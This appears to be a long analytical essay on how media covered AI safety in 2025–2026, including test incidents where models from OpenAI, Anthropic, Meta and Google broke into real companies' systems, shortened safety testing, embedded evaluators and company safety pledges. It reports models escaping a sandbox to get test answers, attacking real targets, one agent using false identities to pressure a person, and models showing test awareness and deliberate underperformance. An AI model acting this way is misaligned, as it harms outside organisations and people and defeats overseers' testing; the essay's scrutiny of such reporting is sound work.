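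Gold (2026) mentioned the test in the headline of CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, then opened the story with "Add Meta to the list of companies with AI agents going rogue." The story later explains the misconfiguration and reports that Meta learned of the breach from Irregular. The opening and the explanation give different impressions of the same event, and many people read only the opening.

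The Associated Press made a clearer mistake in a story that ABC News ran as *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The story began by reporting that Meta had said the model "accessed the internet on its own", but two paragraphs later it quoted Meta's actual explanation, that a misconfiguration had inadvertently let the model online. Reuters got this right just as quickly in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Its first sentence mentioned the partner's error, and the story explained that OpenAI's case was different because its models had found a way onto the internet themselves.

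Politicians also used inaccurate wording. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) said the model had "gained unauthorized internet access and autonomously hacked" an organisation, and mentioned the misconfiguration only afterwards.

The damage remains uncertain. *The Information* reported that the model had altered the victim's internal systems, which Meta's statement neither confirmed nor denied. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a database of AI incidents with software-written summaries, including two incompatible entries on this incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats the alterations as harm to property. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. A researcher who counted incidents from such a database could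 count this one twice, with conflicting records of whether it caused harm.

Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies in May, during another of Irregular's tests. The public learned of it only in September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it and Google confirmed it. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) wrote that the models reportedly took no information and, below the headline, that the details pointed to human error.

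Other outlets described the incident as an escape. The *Journal*'s headline was "Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google's AI", which *The Indian Express* also used and Willison (2026) quoted on a software blog. Moon's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (2026), on the technology site Engadget, had a summary that blamed a misconfiguration by the testing partner. Kitson's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (2026) quoted Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, who called it "a standard evaluation" in which the model had guessed passwords.

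### Whether "escaped" invents an intention

Critics argue that verbs such as "escaped" and "broke out" make a program's behaviour sound like a prisoner's plan. The table compares 15 headlines about the four cases.

| Case | Did the models break through a barrier to get online? | Headlines | Mention a test | Describe an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
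| Meta | No | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | No | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Five headlines describe an escape, but four of those are about models that did not have to break out because the way was already open. OpenAI's models did break out, but four of the five headlines about OpenAI do not mention it. In these cases, escape verbs did not reliably indicate whether a model had escaped. The headlines are not a random sample, so the proportions could differ in the coverage as a whole. Later headline writers may have copied the vocabulary of the OpenAI story without checking whether the facts were the same.

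The critics are right about the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Irregular said that Meta's case "did not involve a sandbox escape", even though this meant its own test environment was at fault. "Rogue" is also a poor word for the Claude incidents, because Anthropic had asked the models to attack a computer and they never pursued any other goal.

The critics are wrong about the OpenAI case. The models were behind a barrier, searched for a way past it and found one. "Broke out" describes that as literally as it would describe water or a fire, and the search was plainly directed at a result. Saying so doesn't require believing that the models were conscious. A headline can still mislead if it lets readers imagine that the models wanted freedom. OpenAI's evidence points to a much narrower aim, getting the answers to a test, which Kahn and Forlini included in only a few more words.

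Some analysts suspected that the companies liked the dramatic version of events. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly summed up Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." A colleague doubted that the models were escaping on their own. Dramatic stories can help a company, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one, but this is a weak explanation of Anthropic's disclosure because the company's statements did little to promote its models. It stressed that Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and it later admitted that its checks before release had not revealed how badly the models could behave.

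### What "misconfiguration" leaves out

The opposite complaint is that companies use dull technical words to hide a model's bad conduct. TechSpot mocked Anthropic's talk of a "failure of operational security" as "classic corpo-speak". Blaming the configuration suits an AI company because a contractor can quickly fix a network setting, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably behave well.

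A misconfiguration explains how Claude got online, but not what it did there. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company must be part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated.

Anthropic tested how much Mythos 5's belief that the systems were not real had affected its behaviour. It restarted the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that the false belief was not the whole problem. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise a real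 system. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

A separate incident involved no misconfiguration. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations during its tests. One agent created false identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

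The companies' explanation is still partly true. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its instructions were also poor, and when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The models were running without the safeguards that customers get, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. An unnamed source told CNN that tests were becoming so complex that mistakes were more likely. Testers who are short of time will catch fewer of those mistakes.

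An accurate headline would therefore need to include both the testers' mistake and what the model did as a result. "Claude attacked three real companies after testers left it online by accident" does both in 12 words. It would also have stayed accurate after Anthropic changed its mind, because it includes no claim about what Claude believed. People on both sides of that September's argument about extinction could have used it.

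There is not enough public information to establish how far Meta's and Google's models were at fault. Adkins said that Gemini had entered websites "it thought were part of the test". Anthropic had made the same kind of claim about a model's beliefs in July and withdrawn it by September. Google used human-like language as an excuse, whereas critics of such language usually worry that it makes AI sound more capable or more frightening than it is. Reporters repeated what Gemini "thought" without comment, though they would have questioned a statement that a model "wanted" to escape.

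## Reports that safety testing is cut short

Since 2025, journalists have reported that AI companies give safety testers too little time and publish safety documents, such as system cards, late. In the best-known case, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, whose accounts outsiders cannot check. A missing system card is easy to confirm, but it provides little evidence of how long the tests lasted. In both kinds of story, journalists treat the public launch as the deadline for safety work, but models can do harm before then, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

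### From six months to a few days

The *Financial Times* published its story in April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), on Investing.com, cites eight people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to assess new models. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes all eight as OpenAI staff or outside testers, who would normally expect several months for testing. People who ran the tests would know how long they had, but an outside tester may not know what OpenAI had tested before handing over the model.

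The reports mainly compared newer models with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 after six months of testing. Some testers of the newer models had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One source recalled that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work, a detail repeated in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

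The sources also criticised what OpenAI tested. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had promised to check whether people could misuse its models, for instance to make biological weapons. Such checks can involve fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. The released version may behave differently from the one tested.

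OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no common standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to Windows Central, OpenAI also said that automation had allowed it to shorten the tests. If that account is right, the company and its critics agreed that testing took less time and disagreed only about whether the shorter tests were worse.

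OpenAI revised its safety framework the following week. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

Many people will have read the story only in summaries, some of which made it broader or more frightening. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) generalized from the testers' recent experience, reporting that OpenAI used to allow months for testing and now allows days. City AM put one tester's word, "reckless", in its headline. Windows Central's headline added "a 99.999999% probability" that AI will doom humanity, which is an estimate by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and is unrelated to how long o3 was tested.

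### Whether fewer days mean less safety

OpenAI's defence is partly right, because the amount of testing that can be done in a day varies. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. If testers had six days with o3, they would have needed to do about 30 times as much each day to match six months of testing. Automation could plausibly achieve that for a fixed list of questions about viruses.

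Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for. If testers needed 60 days to find a capability in GPT-4, they would have to work more than eight times as fast to find it in a week. Software cannot speed up all of this work, because someone has to notice a strange result, find a specialist who understands it and design another experiment. Short testing periods mainly prevent this kind of follow-up.

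The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 is also uneven, because o3 followed a similar model, o1, and testers who had just worked on o1 could reuse their methods. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for AI companies, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research*, a dated list of its contributions to system cards, includes o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. On tests of scheming, o3 scored lower than o1, though it still deceived people in some situations.

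However, testing each model against its predecessor can miss risk that builds up gradually. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. If each model in a series is only slightly riskier than the last, every such finding can be correct while the risk grows considerably across the series.

Despite the criticism of testing checkpoints, the practice has continued. Apollo's list shows that it tested "near-final" checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in 2026. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for testing more checkpoints. On this argument, such tests are a useful addition to testing the final model, though a poor substitute for it, because a scheming model can pass a test of the finished version if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and testers cannot follow its reasoning.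 An earlier version may be clumsier, or its reasoning may be easier to follow.

The anonymous accounts might overstate or understate how often testing is cut short, and it is hard to tell which. People who think their tests were too short have more reason to call a reporter than people who were satisfied. But outside testers need the company's cooperation to get access to the next model, so some unhappy ones will keep quiet. A newspaper could make such a story easier to check by printing when each test began and ended, but those dates might reveal who had talked.

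### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Documents provide firmer evidence. In the same week as the *Financial Times* story, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than existing models. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

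A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, first said on April 2 that the division had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". When the article appeared on April 9, Google had still not published a model card. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether Google had submitted the model to British or American government testers, although the British institute had received earlier versions of Gemini.

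Readers could look for the card themselves and compare its absence with Google's pledges, so they did not have to trust an anonymous source. Nolan and Kahn were also right to call the missing card an "apparent" violation, because the pledges they quote set no deadline.

The experts in the article took a gap in documents as a sign that companies had spent too little time on safety testing, which goes further than this evidence allows. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said that companies which could not keep such basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. But Google said it had tested Gemini before the launch, and nothing in the article contradicts that.

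### From release to document

The delay is simple to calculate:

delay = date of the safety document − date of the public release

| Product | Public release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | None by April 9, 2025 | At least 15 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | None |
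| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | None |

OpenAI's o3, the model at the centre of the complaints about short testing, had its system card on launch day. Claude Opus 4.6's card was also published on time, but Apollo states in its list that it "declined to provide any formal assessment" of the model. A reporter who checked only whether the card was out would have found no problem with either launch.

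Five launches are too few to establish a trend, especially since the two late cases are in the table because journalists had noticed them. Long delays may be less common in 2026, however, because California's SB 53 came into force that January, and a delay like Google's could now be a legal problem as well as a broken promise.

Gradual releases make it less clear how long customers wait for a system card. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns and to have access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Apollo's list dates the system card July 9. If the first customers had received the model on June 26, when Stan's article appeared, they would have waited 13 days for the card, while customers who received it on July 9 would not have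 waited at all.

### Less time, less access and higher costs

By July 2026, complaints about short testing times had spread beyond OpenAI. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study models before release. The *Financial Times* had reported a fall to days more than a year earlier, so the two stories do not necessarily describe one continuous decline. Axios did not name the companies or give the number of testers, some of whom may have worked with companies that had previously allowed them more time.

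The number of days can overstate how much work testers do, because they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its use is limited. Suppose a thorough test needs 20,000 conversations, and two teams evenly split a connection that allows 2,000 a day. Each team would need 20 days, so in a five-day window it could finish only a quarter of the test.

Good tests are also becoming more expensive. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One frontier company told him that its model could search the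 open internet for new flaws instead. That suggestion is risky after the Hugging Face incident, because the model may find flaws in somebody's real systems.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Apollo's results support him. In September 2025, it found strong test awareness and deliberate underperformance in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had observed. Testing such a model for longer may only provide more examples of how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

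Chan says outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". The people best placed to tell reporters about a rushed test therefore risk losing their access if they do.

Government pressure, as well as commercial haste, can keep testers out. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an October report in the *Telegraph* that the Trump administration had dropped a request to American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. The US government had therefore been discouraging this testing itself, three months after it asked OpenAI to slow a launch for security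 reasons. A reader who saw only the September report could easily have concluded that the companies were avoiding scrutiny.

### Harm before the launch

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks the launch is the wrong date to measure safety testing against. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a capable misaligned model will already do damage during training or the company's own tests.

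The Hugging Face incident fits his argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught it, because it happened much earlier in development. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case. OpenAI had given some employees a model trained to work on long tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, earlier systems tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept probing its surroundings. OpenAI added tests based on the failures and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring access.

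Models inside a company may also have fewer protections than the ones it sells. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Hobbhahn has an interest in this argument because it recommends assessments during training, which Apollo wants to do. His point is also much stronger for misalignment than for misuse. A model can act against its developer's wishes as soon as the developer runs it, but a fraudster usually can't use it until the company offers it to customers. A test of whether a chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon should still be complete by launch day.

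Testing models earlier could ease the time pressure, because each day spent testing a finished model can delay its release by a day. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine a model while the company is still training it. They could test successive checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded when something went wrong. The review matters because a developer may remove the visible signs of a problem without removing its cause. But these assessments need access to closely guarded trade secrets, and Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access.

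METR has already carried out one risk assessment on a schedule that didn't depend on product launches. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment.

A fixed waiting period before employees use a model would also give reporters a new date to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, suggests starting with ten days and possibly increasing this to 90. The waiting period would begin when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact contents. Any change to the model would produce a different hash, so the auditor could tell whether employees later received the version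 that testers had examined. This would settle the kind of dispute over checkpoints that OpenAI had with its former employee.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. The wait is short compared with GPT-4's six months, but it applies to a use of AI that launch stories normally leave out.

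The six weeks in Gangwar's headline refer to a delay in starting pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The headline could easily mislead; that of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) is clearer. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would allow for better security and alignment and was not a response to any particular incident. It gives safety staff more time to prepare but does not guarantee testers more time with the finished model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not punish the company for the delay.

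### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident came out, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Such evaluators work inside a company instead of receiving a model shortly before its launch.

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, which gave METR information that reporters could not have got from a public chatbot. ABC News reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This finding from a named organisation bears directly on whether safety research can keep up.

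OpenAI followed on November 16, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Their projects are limited in length and subject. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception and manipulation.

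Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of what Sam Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees matter because they tell evaluators what they are missing. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's assessors were approached by an employee whom OpenAI had not approved in advance, they would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

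OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements are reasonable, because the assessors can see more than a tester with a shared connection and a few days, but much less than an employee.

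The most useful term for journalists may be Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The eight people who spoke to the *Financial Times* in 2025 had no such protection, as far as is publicly known. OpenAI can still remove confidential information from Apollo's final report, but reporters can now ask the assessors on the record whether they had enough time and access. By December 4, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

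## Reports on company promises, research priorities and safety rankings

Reporters also accuse AI companies of giving safety research too few staff and too little computing power, and of dropping promises to stop if their models become too dangerous. The evidence about promises is much better because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, whereas companies release almost none of the figures needed to settle the argument about resources.

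### "Shiny products"

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. His team, Superalignment, was supposed to work out how to control AI before a dangerously capable system arrived. Its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his departure days earlier but was confident that OpenAI would build a safe system. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was merging it into its other research.

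Leike also complained more specifically that the Superalignment team had been "struggling for compute", though OpenAI had publicly pledged it 20 percent of the company's computing resources, according to Lawfare, a site about law and national security. A reporter could almost test this complaint, but would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had, the deadline for giving the team a fifth of it, and how much the team received. Leike did not give these figures. Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. But managers who all take the risk seriously can still fight over scarce computing power, and OpenAI had been divided since its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and then took him back.

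Later writers have repeated Leike's line about shiny products more readily than the one about computing power. In April 2025, Windows Central based the headline of its summary of the *Financial Times* report on shorter testing on the shiny products line, adding "(again)". The article treats that report as apparent confirmation of Leike's complaint, but a company could rush its tests while giving its alignment researchers everything they asked for, or test carefully while denying their requests.

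The article also changes Leike's meaning by giving AGI as an example of a shiny product. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Leike saw it as the reason to do safety research and thought products were a distraction from that research. He had written that OpenAI was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI".

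Ethics Unwrapped, a set of teaching materials from the University of Texas, puts Leike's sentence next to a claim that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left. The claim counts only departures, so it doesn't measure the resources OpenAI had for safety. If 10 of a company's 20 safety researchers leave and it hires 12 others, it has lost half its original safety staff, but the team has grown to 22.

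### From report card to headline

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that also pays online creators to cover AI risk, grades AI companies about twice a year. In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to make companies' practices comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The plan depends on news coverage, and grades suit reporters because they provide a winner, several failures and a comparison with the previous edition. Fortune (2025) reported that few grades in the December 2025 edition rose above a C and that companies got Ds and Fs for existential safety. Stories about the next edition were much the same.

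The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

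| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
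| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

These grades come from the institute's scorecard. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI receives a C+, and the highest grade for existential safety is apparently a C-.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* takes its headline from one of the institute's nine key findings, not from the ranking. This was a good choice because that finding depends least on the experts' opinions. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" in certain circumstances. In the second version, it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold, and the third contains no such commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its highest danger level. OpenAI still promises to halt a model that reaches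 its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it may now relax its requirements if a competitor releases a risky model without comparable protection.

Axios says this matters because the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a "durable alternative" in place. It attributes this claim to the report, although the institute also lists California's SB 53, which is already in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois. People can disagree about whether those laws are durable.

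Axios next gives the grades and quotes a criticism that came from one of the seven experts, who wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In its key findings, the institute attributed this view to "reviewers" and applied it to four companies. Axios attributed it to "the panel", so its readers saw one expert's opinion of Anthropic presented as all seven experts' opinion of most of the industry. Axios also changed the experts' phrase "moving goalpost" to "moving the goalposts" but kept the quotation marks.

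Axios's main caveat is that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. This is fair and useful, but it comes well after the grades, following a warning from the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff" and an account of the method. Axios could have been more specific. The 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The grades therefore reward companies, to a small extent, for agreeing and cooperating with the institute.

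Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Its customers can adapt such a model and add the safety controls they need. Mistral's objection is reasonable for the indicator on protecting safeguards against fine-tuning, since a company can hardly control what people do with a model they have downloaded. But a company that publishes weights can also publish a safety framework, which Mistral had not done. Z.ai and Alibaba also publish weights and ranked higher, and the institute gave all three companies credit for the access this gives outside researchers.

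The story ends with Tegmark's claim that the survey is having an effect inside companies, since more than half now take part. Five companies answered, the same number as in December, when the survey covered only eight, so the share fell from 63 to 56 percent. xAI dropped out for the first time since the first edition.

Axios left out facts from the report that would have made its story less one-sided, and others that would have made it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if their rivals did too. But OpenAI had also told the institute that outsiders finished their safety tests only after many of its own teams were using the model, and that it has no written policy of notifying the authorities if a model exceeds its limit for acceptable risk. These admissions are more informative than a C grade, but they are in an appendix that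 starts on page 110.

### What a letter grade measures

Other outlets found different stories in the same numbers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East began with Anthropic having "eclipsed its competitors". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) made everyone's failure the news. Both are accurate, but the eWeek headline depends on a very small margin. A B- starts at 2.7, and Anthropic scored 2.66. Suppose four experts graded one of the six areas, and one of them had given Anthropic a full letter more. The overall score would have risen by:

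(1 ÷ 4) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.04

That would have been just enough for a B-. The larger gaps are more reliable. For example, no plausible change in one expert's opinion would put DeepSeek level with Google.

The grades measure visible safety practices, such as publishing a framework, paying outside testers or protecting whistleblowers. The institute admits it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also lets a company earn credit for practices that outsiders could not see. xAI had also stopped answering when it fell from fourth to seventh place, so the fall does not prove its safety work got worse.

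eWeek also warned its readers, many of whom buy software for companies, that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, weeks before OpenAI and Anthropic, the two top-ranked companies, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's change annoyed the institute's experts the most. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that does not include this commitment. The company would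 now delay only if it believed it was leading the AI race and considered the catastrophic risks significant, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a summary of an exclusive in *Time*.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it could not tell clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, politicians had turned against regulation, and a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards at the higher levels, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments. Anthropic adds in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it described as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments".

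*Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco for CNN, has a headline that goes on to place the decision "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon". The Pentagon was then threatening to cancel a $200 million contract. But the story attributes the change to competition and cites a source who said it had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* puts more emphasis on the coincidence. Its full headline places the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", and the article suggests that the two events together "arguably paint a chilling picture". It also speculates that a company's ethics get greyer as its valuation rises. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion at the time. Neither outlet had evidence that the Pentagon caused the change. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on mass surveillance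 and autonomous weapons, and dropping a commitment to pause training did not lift them. Chris Painter of METR had also reviewed an early draft of the policy, so Anthropic did not write it in response to that day's ultimatum.

Semafor covered the decision in three short paragraphs and did not mention the Pentagon. It quoted a board member's remark that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast". It described the old trigger as models outstripping "safety research", but the policy compared a model's capabilities with the safeguards around it. Futurism presented the decision as a loss of innocence, with Anthropic following OpenAI, the company its founders had left.

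CNN also misreported Anthropic's reasoning. Duffy and Eadicicco wrote that Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, and that Anthropic now suggested this had not happened. The announcement lists this among the policy's successes, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic thought the attempt to build agreement about the risks and get governments to act had failed. CNN also reported that Anthropic had said its old policy could hinder its ability to compete. The announcement contains no such statement, though readers may reasonably suspect that it is true.

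The CNN, Engadget and Semafor stories all omit the first of Anthropic's reasons, which is the most relevant to whether safety research can keep up with launches. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but acknowledged in writing that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Engadget came closest to reporting this, by quoting Painter's view that methods of assessing risk "are not keeping up with the pace of capabilities".

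Verbs such as "ditches" and "drops" are fair, since the commitment to pause is gone. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would achieve little has some force, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company still hoped others would join in. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to restore the commitment. In a comment the institute published with the results, Stuart Russell, one of its experts, went further and said companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The new policies may permit such releases, but that doesn't show that companies are planning them. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model in November even though the old commitment was gone, but nobody outside the company could have counted on that. The rules also keep changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

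### What company researchers publish

Published papers offer one way to test the complaint that companies neglect safety research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

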